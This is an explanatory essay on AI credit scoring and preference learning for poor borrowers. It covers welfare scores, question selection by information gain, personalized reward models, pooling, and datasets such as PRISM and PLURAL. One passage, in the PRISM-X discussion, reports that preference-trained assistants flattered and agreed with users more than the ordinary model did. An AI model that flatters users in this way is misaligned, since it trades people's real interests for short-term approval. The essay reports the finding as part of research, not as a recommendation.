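If lenders can predict profit much better than benefit, better algorithms may mainly help them make money. Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026), in *Profits and Social Impacts*, tested this with data from lenders in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia that had approved some borderline applicants at random. According to Altiorem's summary, *Profits and social impacts*, the researchers calculated what would have happened if each lender had approved only the third of applicants with the highest predicted profit.

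| | South Africa | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in profit margin, lending to the most profitable third | 7.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Rise in profit margin, lending to the most profitable third in each income band | 3.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Estimated effect of the first policy on borrowers' income | +18% | +47% |
| Standard error of that estimate | 31% | 37% |

In Bosnia, the models could not reliably predict which applicants would be profitable. In South Africa and the Philippines, choosing applicants for profit would have excluded more women and more people on low incomes. Requiring the lender to choose the same share from each fifth of the income distribution would have cost it roughly half of the extra margin in South Africa and about a third in the Philippines.

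The income estimates suggest that the most profitable borrowers might also gain from their loans, but are too imprecise to use. The South African figure is compatible with anything from a 43% fall in income to a 79% rise, and the Philippine figure with anything from a 26% fall to a 120% rise. A lender could not have used income effects from these trials as the welfare score in Rolf and colleagues' formula, even though the trials assigned loans at random. Altiorem draws the worrying implication that lenders will get better at predicting profit faster than anyone gets better at predicting benefit, so regulators or socially minded investors may have to insist on social targets.

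The study therefore strengthens the objection to using repayment and profit as targets, but it also casts doubt on the proposed remedy. Choosing applicants within income bands is a cruder alternative that needs no welfare score. It protects poorer applicants' access to credit, which helps them only if the loans are beneficial.

### Who chooses the measure of welfare

Anyone who builds a welfare score has to define welfare, and the definition can determine whether a loan counts as beneficial. In the Nigerian trial, approval raised subjective well-being but had no significant effect on income or resilience, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. A lender that measured welfare by income would have had little reason to approve the low-scoring customers whom the well-being score favoured. The timing of the survey also matters. CGAP warns that harm from repeated borrowing builds up over successive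 loans, so a survey after three months could miss it.

Critics can also object to giving lenders the power to refuse loans on these grounds at all. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the lender refuses applicant A, who wants the loan and would repay it, because a model predicts that A will be worse off. A may want the money for a funeral or a child's school fees, which matter to A whether or not they improve A's answers to a depression questionnaire. And if the score is as noisy as the ones tested so far, the lender will often misjudge who would benefit, even by its own measure of benefit.

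One reply is that lenders who predict only repayment or profit have also chosen how to weigh the borrower's welfare, since they have set $\alpha$ to zero and given it no weight. Rolf and colleagues show that many fairness rules also amount to a choice of welfare scores. For instance, a lender that sets a separate profit threshold for each income band acts as if it placed a particular value on lending to people in that band. If the lender writes that value down, other people can at least dispute it.

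Rolf and colleagues also hope to separate the problem of defining welfare, which social scientists have studied at length, from the problem of optimising it. A regulator or a group of borrowers could choose a measure, and engineers could use the same formula for any measure chosen. This is only partly convincing, because some measures are much easier to predict than others. If a lender chooses well-being because effects on income are too noisy to estimate, it has picked the measure to suit the available data, and well-being becomes another proxy. The formula also adds up individual gains and losses, so a large gain for one borrower can outweigh harm to several others.

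Sharma and Wilder's findings answer a narrower objection, that predicting benefit neglects the worst off. In their simulation with the improved model, predicting benefit usually remained the better choice until a policymaker gave someone at high risk at least 4.5 times as much weight as someone at low risk. That ratio was lower when the data were badly biased. The result addresses whose gains should count for more, but doesn't settle what counts as a gain. Sharma and Wilder also accept that a policymaker who believes vulnerable people have a claim to help, whatever its effect, may prefer to select them directly.

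*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* suggests a less intrusive option, which is for regulators to make lenders disclose welfare estimates for auditing. A regulator could then check whether a lender's customers were better off on average, without anyone using a noisy score to refuse a particular person. The regulator would still have to choose how to measure welfare, and the measure could easily miss what borrowers care about. CGAP acknowledges that its 405 studies reflect what outside researchers decided to measure and leave out how borrowers themselves weigh the risks of a loan. The Nigerian index does use customers' own answers, but researchers chose the questions and how much each one should count.

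## The case for asking people what they want

Borrowers know things about their own loans that researchers and lenders cannot see, so some designers would rather ask them. They think a few good questions can make up for missing records. For example, the lender's records can't show whether the Nairobi trader borrowed in a month when it was her turn to receive the savings group's pot, and so didn't need the loan. Somebody could find out by asking her whose turn it was.

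Asking about savings would also distinguish an impatient trader who has them from a patient one who doesn't, if both answer truthfully. The trial of larger loans in Egypt gives this view some support, though its researchers had to test and question borrowers at length before they could predict who would gain, and a system that can ask only three or four questions has to choose them well.

### Choosing the next question

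Suppose a chat assistant knows only that the trader needs money, and considers four needs equally likely: stock, school fees, rent and an emergency. Entropy measures how uncertain it is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of need $i$. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Four equally likely needs have an entropy of 2 bits. A question's expected information gain is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer.

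Four equally likely needs amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking "Is it for a bill with a fixed date?" separates school fees and rent from stock and an emergency. Either answer leaves two equally likely needs, or 1 bit, so the question removes 1 bit. Asking "Is it for stock?" separates one need from the other three. A yes, which has a 25% chance, identifies the need. A no leaves three equally likely needs, or 1.58 bits. On average 1.19 bits remain, so this question removes only 0.81 bits.

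If a person has one of four equally likely needs, two yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining needs will always identify it. Asking about the needs one by one takes 2.25 questions on average. With 16 equally likely needs, the first method takes four questions and the second takes more than eight on average.

People also misunderstand questions or answer carelessly. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, allow for this with an equivalent formula:

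$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average } H(\text{answer} \mid \text{need})$$

The gain from a question is the system's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the person's need. If the trader gives the wrong answer to the fixed-date question one time in ten, the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, and the clearer question about stock becomes the better choice. A question she would answer at random has zero gain, however hard her answer is to predict.

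Language models have not been good at choosing questions unaided. In BED-LLM, the model lists possible answers, discards any that conflict with the replies so far, proposes several questions and asks the one it estimates will be most informative. Across many versions of the game 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over telling the model to ask something informative. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the success rate at guessing animals rose from 45% to 93%. It was 25% when the researchers removed the step that discards conflicting guesses. Another language model answered all the questions, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond.

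Developers can also train a model to ask useful questions. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, taught a small language model to imitate a program that calculates information gain. After ten questions to a simulated film viewer, the film it recommended ranked on average about a tenth of the way down the viewer's list, compared with halfway down before training. But the skill did not carry over to a kind of task they had left out of training, so a model trained to ask about films may be poor at asking about loans.

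Information gain also doesn't measure whether an answer would change what the assistant suggests. Suppose the assistant would suggest the same loan for stock, school fees or rent, but would send someone with an emergency to a clinic's hardship fund. The only question worth asking is then "Is it an emergency?", even though it yields 0.81 bits and the fixed-date question yields 1.

### Four ways of asking

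The least structured method lets a language model word the questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their version generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 asked people about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal bread, or what counts as a valid email address, and then predicted their answers to new cases. Its questions were open-ended, yes/no or about invented examples. Other participants wrote out their preferences without being questioned, and some did so inaccurately. One wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one that ended in .edu.

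PReF, the method of Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, asks people to choose between two answers from a chatbot. It assumes that everyone cares about the same few qualities in different proportions:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_i^j\,\phi^j(x,y)$$

Here $r_i$ is how much person $i$ likes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\phi^j$ scores the answer on one quality, such as brevity or formality, and $\lambda_i^j$ is how much the person cares about that quality. The system learns the qualities from many people's choices, so it only has to estimate a few weights $\lambda_i^j$ for a new person. For each comparison, it shows the person the pair of answers for which its prediction of their choice is least certain. In tests on simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

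Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, use a similar model but allow for mistaken answers. Their method, AMPLe, picks comparisons that the person seems equally likely to decide either way. Each answer makes conflicting possibilities less likely without ruling them out. With a 10% allowance for error, the trader's yes to the fixed-date question would raise the probability of school fees and rent from 25% to 45% each, and lower that of stock and an emergency to 5% each. If she had pressed the wrong key, later answers could correct the mistake.

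Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, build a reward model from a conversation. A person looks at examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explains, for example, why each is or isn't respectful. The system suggests which criteria they seem to be using and others they might consider, then asks about the cases that are hardest for it to judge. A language model then takes the whole conversation as input and uses it to judge new behaviour.

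| Method | Who answered | Effort per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | 388 people: English speakers from the crowdwork site Prolific, and some US computer science students | 5 minutes | Better predictions than from people's own written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons |
| PReF | 28 volunteers | 15 comparisons | People preferred its answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time |
| AMPLe | Simulated users | 20 to 40 comparisons with four qualities to weigh | Its answers beat those learned from random comparisons 76% of the time |
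| Reflective dialogue | 30 people from the University of Waterloo in Canada | 16 to 18 minutes on average | Accuracy of 68% against 59% without the reflective part, and 65% against 53% in a second task |

These gains are real and took little effort, but they are modest. The 95% confidence interval for PReF's 67% runs from 57% to 77%. Yes/no questions were GATE's most consistent format and beat written instructions on all three topics, though the evidence on stealing bread was inconclusive. None of the four teams reports testing its method on people in the informal economy, and none asked about money.

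PReF can also miss what matters to people unlike those it learned from. If the trader cares whether a reply on the shared phone would reveal her debts to her sister, and no learned quality captures that, more comparisons won't uncover it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compares several methods on simulated users with very diverse tastes. PReF scored 94.4 out of 100 for users in its training data but only 81.1 for new ones, while a single model for everyone scored 90.5 on the new users.

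### Choosing whom to ask

Developers who train a model on many people's preferences can't ask everyone everything. They can have an AI guess most of the answers and spend a fixed budget on collecting real ones, but the guesses will be less accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) proposes a rule called welfare-aware preference acquisition for spending that budget.

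The rule gives each person a score $U$, which is 1 minus the average squared error in the answers the system holds for them. A real answer has no error, so buying one raises the score. At each step the system buys the answer with the largest gain in welfare, which is approximately

$$\frac{s}{M} \times w \times (U+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

Here $s$ is the estimated error in the AI's guess, $M$ is the number of questions per person, $w$ is a weight the developer gives the person and $\varepsilon$ is a constant set at 0.5. The setting $\rho$ controls how strongly the rule favours people the system currently represents badly. At $\rho = 1$ it doesn't favour them at all. At $\rho = -5$, correcting an error of a given size counts about 1.6 times as much for someone with a score of 0.77 as for someone with 0.87. Each purchase raises that person's score, which lowers their priority.

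The main test used invented people and preferences, with the people grouped by region. The table gives scores out of 100 for the African group when the system gets real answers to 20% of the questions. The "chosen group" is a random tenth of the people, and the developer can double their weight.

| How the system spends the budget | Average | Worst-served tenth | Chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys no real answers | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
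| Picks at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| New rule, everyone equal ($\rho = 1$) | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| New rule, double weight for the chosen group and $\rho = -5$ | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The worst-served tenth gained a lot, mostly because the rule is good at finding wrong guesses. Favouring badly represented people added only 0.08 to 0.29 points to their score when everyone had equal weight. Doubling the chosen group's weight, without favouring badly represented people, raised the group's score by 9 to 10 points across the four main regions but left everyone else somewhat worse off.

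Ding and colleagues then trained models on the resulting data. When a fifth of the answers were real, the models closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between models trained only on AI guesses and models trained only on real answers. The developer's priorities mattered much less at this stage. In the two regions where the researchers varied them, no score for people in the training data moved by more than 0.13 points.

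The estimate of $s$ is the weak point for someone like the trader. The system doesn't have her true answer until it asks her, so it estimates the error by comparing one model's prediction with those of three others. If all four give 95% probability to something false about market traders, the estimated error is 0.05, compared with 0.25 when all four give 50%. The system would then spend its budget elsewhere, and she couldn't correct the mistake because it would never ask her.

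*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses both the questions and the respondents over several rounds, and fills in missing answers from people with similar attributes. This method needs even fewer questions, but it relies on similar people giving similar answers.

### What people say they want from AI

Methods that offer only fixed choices can miss much of what people want. In a broader survey, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 people's written instructions for how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that came close to majority support, at 49%, and people meant different things by it. Some wanted sourced facts that reflect expert consensus, and others wanted knowledge even if it is unpopular. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33%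 against. Many also gave conditions, such as behaviour they would accept only on request, which a choice between two answers can't express.

People's choices did not always match what they said they valued. The researchers checked 50 of the survey participants' conversations with chatbots and found 12 replies that contained factual claims. Nine of those replies had at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the reply with the most errors. Asking people what they value can therefore reveal a wish for accuracy that their choices don't show.

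The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, including representative samples of the British and American populations. The abstract lists 75 countries of origin, but according to the limitations section, only one African and two South American countries were represented. The two counts may refer to different things, such as birthplace and residence. The survey left out anyone who doesn't speak English or doesn't do paid tasks online, which excludes most people in the informal economy. It took 13 minutes and the typical answer was about 40 words long, so the answers record what came to mind first.

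### Answers that suit the asker

The trader may tell a lender whatever she thinks will get her the loan. If she believes lenders approve of stock and disapprove of rent arrears, she will say "stock" whatever the money is for, and the lender will learn nothing from asking. Questions can influence answers even when nothing is at stake. In the experiment on respect, five of the 21 participants reconsidered their definitions after seeing the system's suggestions.

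Blair and colleagues regard that as a benefit, because people often have no settled view on an unfamiliar subject and need to work one out. This is plausible, but we can't tell from their study which people thought harder and which adopted the computer's idea. It would help to know whether participants held the same view a week later, or after talking to a system that made different suggestions.

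The GATE experiments tested this more directly. Li and colleagues compared the later judgments of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written instructions without being questioned, and found no shift. With only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, they could have missed a small shift, and individual changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out. The participants also had nothing to gain from a particular answer, whereas the trader has a reason to distort hers. A lender could reduce that incentive by using her answer only to set the repayment date, not to decide whether she gets the loan.

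### The cost of answering

GATE's users typed in English, and PReF's volunteers read 30 pairs of chatbot answers. A trader with customers waiting may not have time for either, and many people in the informal economy don't read easily or don't speak English. Sending someone to interview the trader would cost too much for a small loan.

One reply is to multiply a question's expected information gain by the probability that people will answer it. Fukuda and Inoue (2026) do this in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, estimating the probability from earlier response rates. If the trader answered, a menu of all four needs would yield 2 bits and a balanced yes/no question 1 bit. But if only 40% of people answer menus and 90% answer yes/no questions, the expected gains are 0.8 and 0.9 bits, so the method would ask the yes/no question.

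Fukuda and Inoue tested this only in simulations, and their aim was to estimate a whole population's preferences. Their method doesn't change its estimate when someone doesn't reply. If people who can't read the question have different needs from those who can, the estimate will reflect only those who can, and asking more of the same questions will reduce its calculated uncertainty without making it more accurate.

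Easier formats are a more promising reply. GATE's users found yes/no questions and examples less mentally demanding than writing instructions, and Li and colleagues point out that the same approach could work in speech. A spoken yes/no question in Swahili would remove much of the difficulty for the trader, though the researchers did not test one.

### Preferences lowered by hardship

Even a truthful answer may understate what someone needs, because people who have gone without for a long time can learn to want less. The philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asked why we should judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have shrunk to fit what is available. He was concerned about wants that change without people noticing,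 and did not object to people deliberately adjusting their aims.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that a society should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy and move about freely, and not by their satisfaction alone. Sen, writing about poverty, cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which widows were far less likely than widowers to say that their health was poor, although widows were an especially deprived group. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described a woman who carried bricks at an Indian kiln for less than the men earned and did not think this was wrong.

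When people have low expectations, their answers can mislead an AI system trained on them. If every lender a trader knows charges 10% a month, she may say that 10% is fair. A model trained on thousands of such answers could predict that poor borrowers are content with expensive credit and recommend more of it.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader accepts that deprivation can lead people to prefer things that harm them, but denies that this makes them incapable of judging their own lives. A woman who eats last and gets the least food may be protecting her place in a household she can't afford to leave. Her choice reflects her bad options, and she may object strongly to other parts of her situation. Khader therefore argues that a worrying preference should prompt outsiders to talk with the person and help improve her options, but doesn't entitle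 them to overrule her.

A system could follow this advice by asking about options as well as satisfaction. It could ask the trader what she would do if a bank offered the same loan at 2%, or if she had KSh 1,000 in savings, rather than only whether 10% is fair. If she would drop the phone loan, she was making the best of what was available. If she would keep the savings and still borrow, she might explain that relatives would ask for any money they knew she had put aside. Such questions take longer to answer than yes-or-no ones, and low expectations could affect these answers too. But the questions let her dispute a designer's guess about which of her preferences hardship has lowered.

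## The case for learning from similar people

A trader with customers waiting will answer only a few of a system's questions, however well it chooses them. Supporters of pooling would fill the gaps with data from people who resemble her. For example, if most traders who share a phone want replies that don't mention their debts, an assistant could assume at first that she does too, and adjust its replies if she objects.

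Developers of chat assistants already pool people's preferences, usually treating everyone as one group. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model that scores the quality of answers. Then they train the assistant to give answers that score highly.

### What an average does to a minority

Most reward models use the noisy-choice formula. With two answers and $\beta = 1$, the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

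$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If 90% of people prefer A to B, the gap that fits their choices is the log-odds, ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. That gap fits both a population in which everyone leans towards A and one in which a tenth of people always want B.

Training then multiplies the assistant's odds of giving A instead of B by $e^{t \times \text{gap}}$, where $t$ is how strongly the developers optimise for high scores. The table shows how often the assistant gives A if it was equally likely to give either answer before training.

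| Strength $t$ | 90% of people prefer A | 55% of people prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 55% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 73% |
| 20 | Practically always | 98% |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong optimisation can magnify even small gaps in this way. Holding a vote instead of averaging scores wouldn't help the people who want B. Nash learning, for example, looks for answers that no other answer would beat in a vote, and here it would always give A too. Collecting more comparisons from each person is more promising. One comparison per person can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, but under some conditions two are enough to work out what mix of tastes a population contains.

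Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave an early proof in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model fails minorities. They showed that the shared reward must differ from a group's own reward by at least a minimum amount, which grows as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. More data of the same kind cannot remove this difference. They also trained reward models on the choices of two groups with different tastes, both simulated by GPT-4, and varied the size of the groups.

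| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

At ten to one, the model was wrong about the minority more often than it was right, which is worse than the 50% that guessing would score. To fix this, the researchers sorted people into groups by their choices, fit a reward model for each group, and kept training the assistant for whichever group it currently served worst. When GPT-4 judged the resulting answers by each group's tastes, it preferred them to the original model's 57.5% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. With a single reward model and a ten-to-one split, the figures were 55% and 45%.

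The method can only protect groups that are in the data, and the researchers set the number of groups to two in advance. Real people are harder to sort, so much of the later work has tried to represent finer differences or to avoid sorting people at all.

### How pooling works for one person

Suppose an assistant is estimating how often the trader would choose small daily repayments over one payment at the end of the month. Among traders in its data, the mean rate is 0.30 and the variance between individuals is 0.04. Each answer she gives is a noisy measure of her preference, with an error variance of 0.25. Her true rate is 0.70.

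A pooled estimate weights each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. After $n$ answers, that gives

$$\text{estimate}=w\times\text{her average answer}+(1-w)\times\text{group mean},\qquad w=\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.25/n}$$

| Her answers | Weight on her own data | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.68 |

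Pooling is worthwhile because four answers alone are a poor guide. Without pooling, the typical error after four answers would be 0.25 for anyone in the group. Pooling cuts it to 0.16 on average, but raises it slightly, to 0.26, for this trader because she is unusual for her group.

The arithmetic is the same if the trader is typical of market traders but the system has put her in the wrong group. If 0.30 is the average for office workers and market traders average 0.70, the system's estimate is still 0.24 too low after four answers, but only 0.02 too low after a hundred. A wrong group therefore causes the largest errors for people with the least data, the people pooling is supposed to help.

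### Deciding who is similar

A system can choose a group by recorded traits, such as age, country or occupation. However, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrow groups may contain too little data to train on. For example, women who sell second-hand clothes in Nairobi and share a phone might be a good group for the trader, but a dataset may not include any of them.

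Checking a model's predictions only for a broad group can miss mistakes about the smaller groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equal-sized groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer A. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts that half of all people prefer A.

A system can describe each person as a weighted blend of a few shared components, as PReF does, instead of assigning people to groups. *LoRe* (2025) takes a similar approach and, in its own tests, predicted new users' preferences more accurately than rival methods.

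Results with real people are less impressive. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on preferences that 1,500 people had given in 2023. The model learned a set of shared components and a separate blend of them for each person. Two years later, 530 of those people chatted with four models without knowing which was which.

| Model | Share of first replies chosen as best | Rating compared with the ordinary model, out of 100 |
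|---|---|---|
| Trained with a blend for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's preferences together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Ordinary model given a written profile of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied set of people, and adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points. Kirk and colleagues suggest this is because people's preferences overlap a lot, or because participants returned to topics the pooled model had already learned. Thin data may also have limited the gain from adapting, since the median person in the 2023 dataset had made only 19 comparisons. The models that used written profiles did badly partly because they gave shorter answers. The researchers caution that they used small models.

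The model gives anyone outside its training data a generic blend, so the trader would at first get something close to the pooled version. She might also get more flattery. Both trained models agreed with and praised users more than the ordinary model did, and people rated such replies higher. Training on pooled preferences can therefore give an assistant habits that people enjoy in a short test but that don't serve their interests.

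Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train a set of reward models without having to decide who is similar. For each pair of answers, A and B, the share of models that score A higher should match the share of people who prefer A. If 90% of people prefer A, nine out of ten equally weighted models should score it higher. They call such a set pairwise calibrated, and measure a set's error as the average squared difference between the two shares. They prove that the number of models needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard, so they add models one at a time, training each on the disagreements that the earlier ones failed to capture.

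Such a set keeps the minority's view but doesn't identify who holds it. If the trader wants B and the assistant picks a model at random, she gets B one time in ten. She does better if the assistant shows her both answers or lets her choose. The researchers also prove that developers can drop the models that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. This helps exclude extreme views, but a small group with unusual needs could look just as extreme.

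### When differences between people help

A system that learns a shared set of qualities needs users who differ. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, which uses the same model of users as PReF, Kang (2026) states that the users' weights must together cover every direction in which a mistake about the qualities could change someone's best answer. One way to guarantee this is for the weights to vary enough that every mistake shows up for at least one user.

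When the condition holds, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Regret is the value users lose when the system gives them something other than their best answer. When the condition fails, the theorem shows that the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a companion result for systems that learn from stored comparisons, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the regret the developer will accept.

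These are strong guarantees, and they rest on strong assumptions:

- There is a fixed, finite set of users, and the system knows which of them is choosing.
- Each user's reward is a weighted sum of the same qualities.
- The true preferences lie within a bounded class of models that the system considers.
- For every user and request, the best answer beats the next best by at least some minimum margin.

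As Kang states it, the result for stored comparisons follows from these assumptions without the diversity condition, so it is hard to say how much diversity contributes. The tests were also simulations. In the main one, ten invented users made a total of 400,000 choices, or about 40,000 each, while the trader might make four.

The first assumption fails when people share a phone or when a new user arrives. If the trader is the first user to care whether a reply reveals her debts, the system may have misunderstood that quality, and no earlier user's choices would have exposed the mistake.

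### Who is in the data

Whether pooling can help her therefore depends on whose preferences developers have collected. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgments come from a very small group of people, some of whom work for the developer. HH, an influential dataset from Anthropic, had 115 annotators.

Newer datasets are broader. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which Kirk and colleagues later used, recruited English-speaking crowdworkers around the world. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset collected at Meta that is mostly in languages other than English. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from a survey of values in 92 countries and used language models to turn people's answers into realistic requests,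 each with a preferred and a rejected reply.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 in 75 countries | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 2,000 in 20 countries |
| How researchers reached them | The crowdwork site Prolific | A data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour | Face-to-face survey interviews |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 | About 500,000, all written by language models |
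| Share not in English | 1% | 66% | None |
| Traits used to balance the sample | Age, gender and ethnicity, in the UK and US only | Age, gender and ethnicity, for 2,215 people | Sex, age and education |

None of the three datasets was balanced by occupation, so informal workers appear only by chance. They are probably scarce in PRISM, since Agarwal and colleagues count more than 40% of its participants as British or American. Community Alignment's annotators had paid work with a labelling platform, unlike most market traders in Brazil or India.

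PLURAL is the most likely to include people like the trader. Its source survey used in-person interviews with nationally representative samples, including one from Zimbabwe, in a region where most workers are informal. But the interviews covered values, such as the importance of family and leisure, so a language model extrapolated everything in PLURAL about particular decisions. Agarwal and colleagues could not ask Zimbabweans to check the results because Prolific had too few of them. In the automatic test, training on PLURAL reduced a model's distance from countries' cultural profiles by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives, but those profiles came from surveys of middle managers.

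Even a dataset full of traders would miss some of their preferences if the answers they chose from were too similar. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries and compared their preferences with the usual answers of 21 language models. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four candidate answers independently, an average of only 30% of the sets included one that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression, so a trader who wanted the safer advice would usually not have been offered it. Asking the model to write four answers together, reflecting diverse values, raised the figure to 53%. Community Alignment uses this method.

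A reward model may also work poorly in languages that were rare in its training data. *Relic* (2025) gives an example in which a safety reward model scored an unsafe answer above a safe one in Bodo, an Indian language with little training data, but not in English or Hindi. Lenders run a similar risk when they use a credit model from one country in another.

### Language models as stand-ins

If too few informal workers answer surveys, a developer could ask a language model to answer as they would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to research by Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced broad patterns in US political surveys by giving a model the demographic details of respondents. Later studies found that simulated answers can misrepresent the variation within a population and change with the order and labelling of the options.

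Accuracy also depends on the question. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, 2025) compared nearly 190,000 synthetic profiles with a Chilean opinion survey. Accuracy was above 90% on questions about trust but varied widely on the others. The profiles matched the survey most closely for people aged 45 to 59.

Kirk and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a stand-in for particular people. They gave it each participant's profile and had it rank the same four models the participant had ranked. Across all trials, its rankings were almost the same as people's, with a correlation of at least 0.98. But it picked a given person's favourite only 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

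The stand-ins were also much more alike than the people they imitated. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model listed as best in 45% of trials and the last in 7%. They could show a developer which assistant people like on average, but they were a poor guide to what one person wants. The researchers used an older model and a simple method, so newer simulators may do better.

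When a model knows only a person's traits, it may rely on them too much. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a benchmark, based on two large social surveys, in which language models treated identity as a better predictor of attitudes than it is among real people. In the pooling formula, this error means underestimating how much traders differ. If a system set the variance between traders at 0.01 instead of 0.04, the weight on the trader's four answers would fall from 0.39 to 0.14, and the expected estimate from 0.46 to 0.36.

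Developers could correct such errors by comparing the stand-ins' answers with those of real informal workers, but they would then need the answers the stand-ins were meant to replace. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), which presents a method for simulating surveys, warns that the simulated results may misrepresent under-represented populations and should not replace public consultation or guide high-stakes decisions.

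### The stereotyping objection

Critics can object that pooling is a form of stereotyping. The trader gets advice, or a loan decision, based on what other people want or do, and she may never learn which people. Participants in PRISM-X also rated methods that use people's stated preferences and ratings as more acceptable (an average of 74 out of 100) than methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history (53).

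Supporters can answer that a system has to start from some assumption. If it ignores what it knows about market traders, it will judge a trader by the average of everyone in its data, who may be mostly crowdworkers in richer countries. That is also a judgment based on other people, and probably a worse one. Supporters can also group people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, which avoids assuming that women or market traders think alike. Wu and Bodhwani would use traits only to define groups and check how well a system serves them, without assuming that everyone in a group shares one view.

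These answers are most convincing when the system treats the group's average as a first guess and says so. An assistant can use the guess to decide what to ask the trader next, and her replies will gradually outweigh it. But adding more traders to the data doesn't correct a bias that the whole group shares, such as expectations lowered by hardship.

A group average does more damage when a system uses it to refuse someone. A lender that turns the trader down doesn't learn whether she would have repaid (the missing-labels problem), so it will judge her by the group average again the next time she applies.

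## The case for limits on inference and lending

The approaches described so far would help lenders and chat assistants learn more about the trader or make better guesses about her. Supporters of limits doubt that this will help her if whoever is guessing has aims other than serving her interests. They want lawmakers to decide what a lender may collect and infer, and how it may use the results, before anyone improves the lender's models.

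When the trader borrows KSh 1,000 for stock, she makes a profit of KSh 300 before paying the KSh 100 loan charge. If the lender works out that she has no savings this month and how much the stock will earn, it could raise the charge to KSh 290. She would still borrow, because gaining KSh 10 is better than gaining nothing, but she would be KSh 190 worse off because the lender understood her options correctly.

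Competition would restrain the lender if borrowers compared charges, but many don't know what they are paying. Facts about a borrower's relationships can be used against her too. A contact list may be little help in judging whether she can repay, but it gives a debt collector the phone numbers of people she would badly want to hide her debt from.

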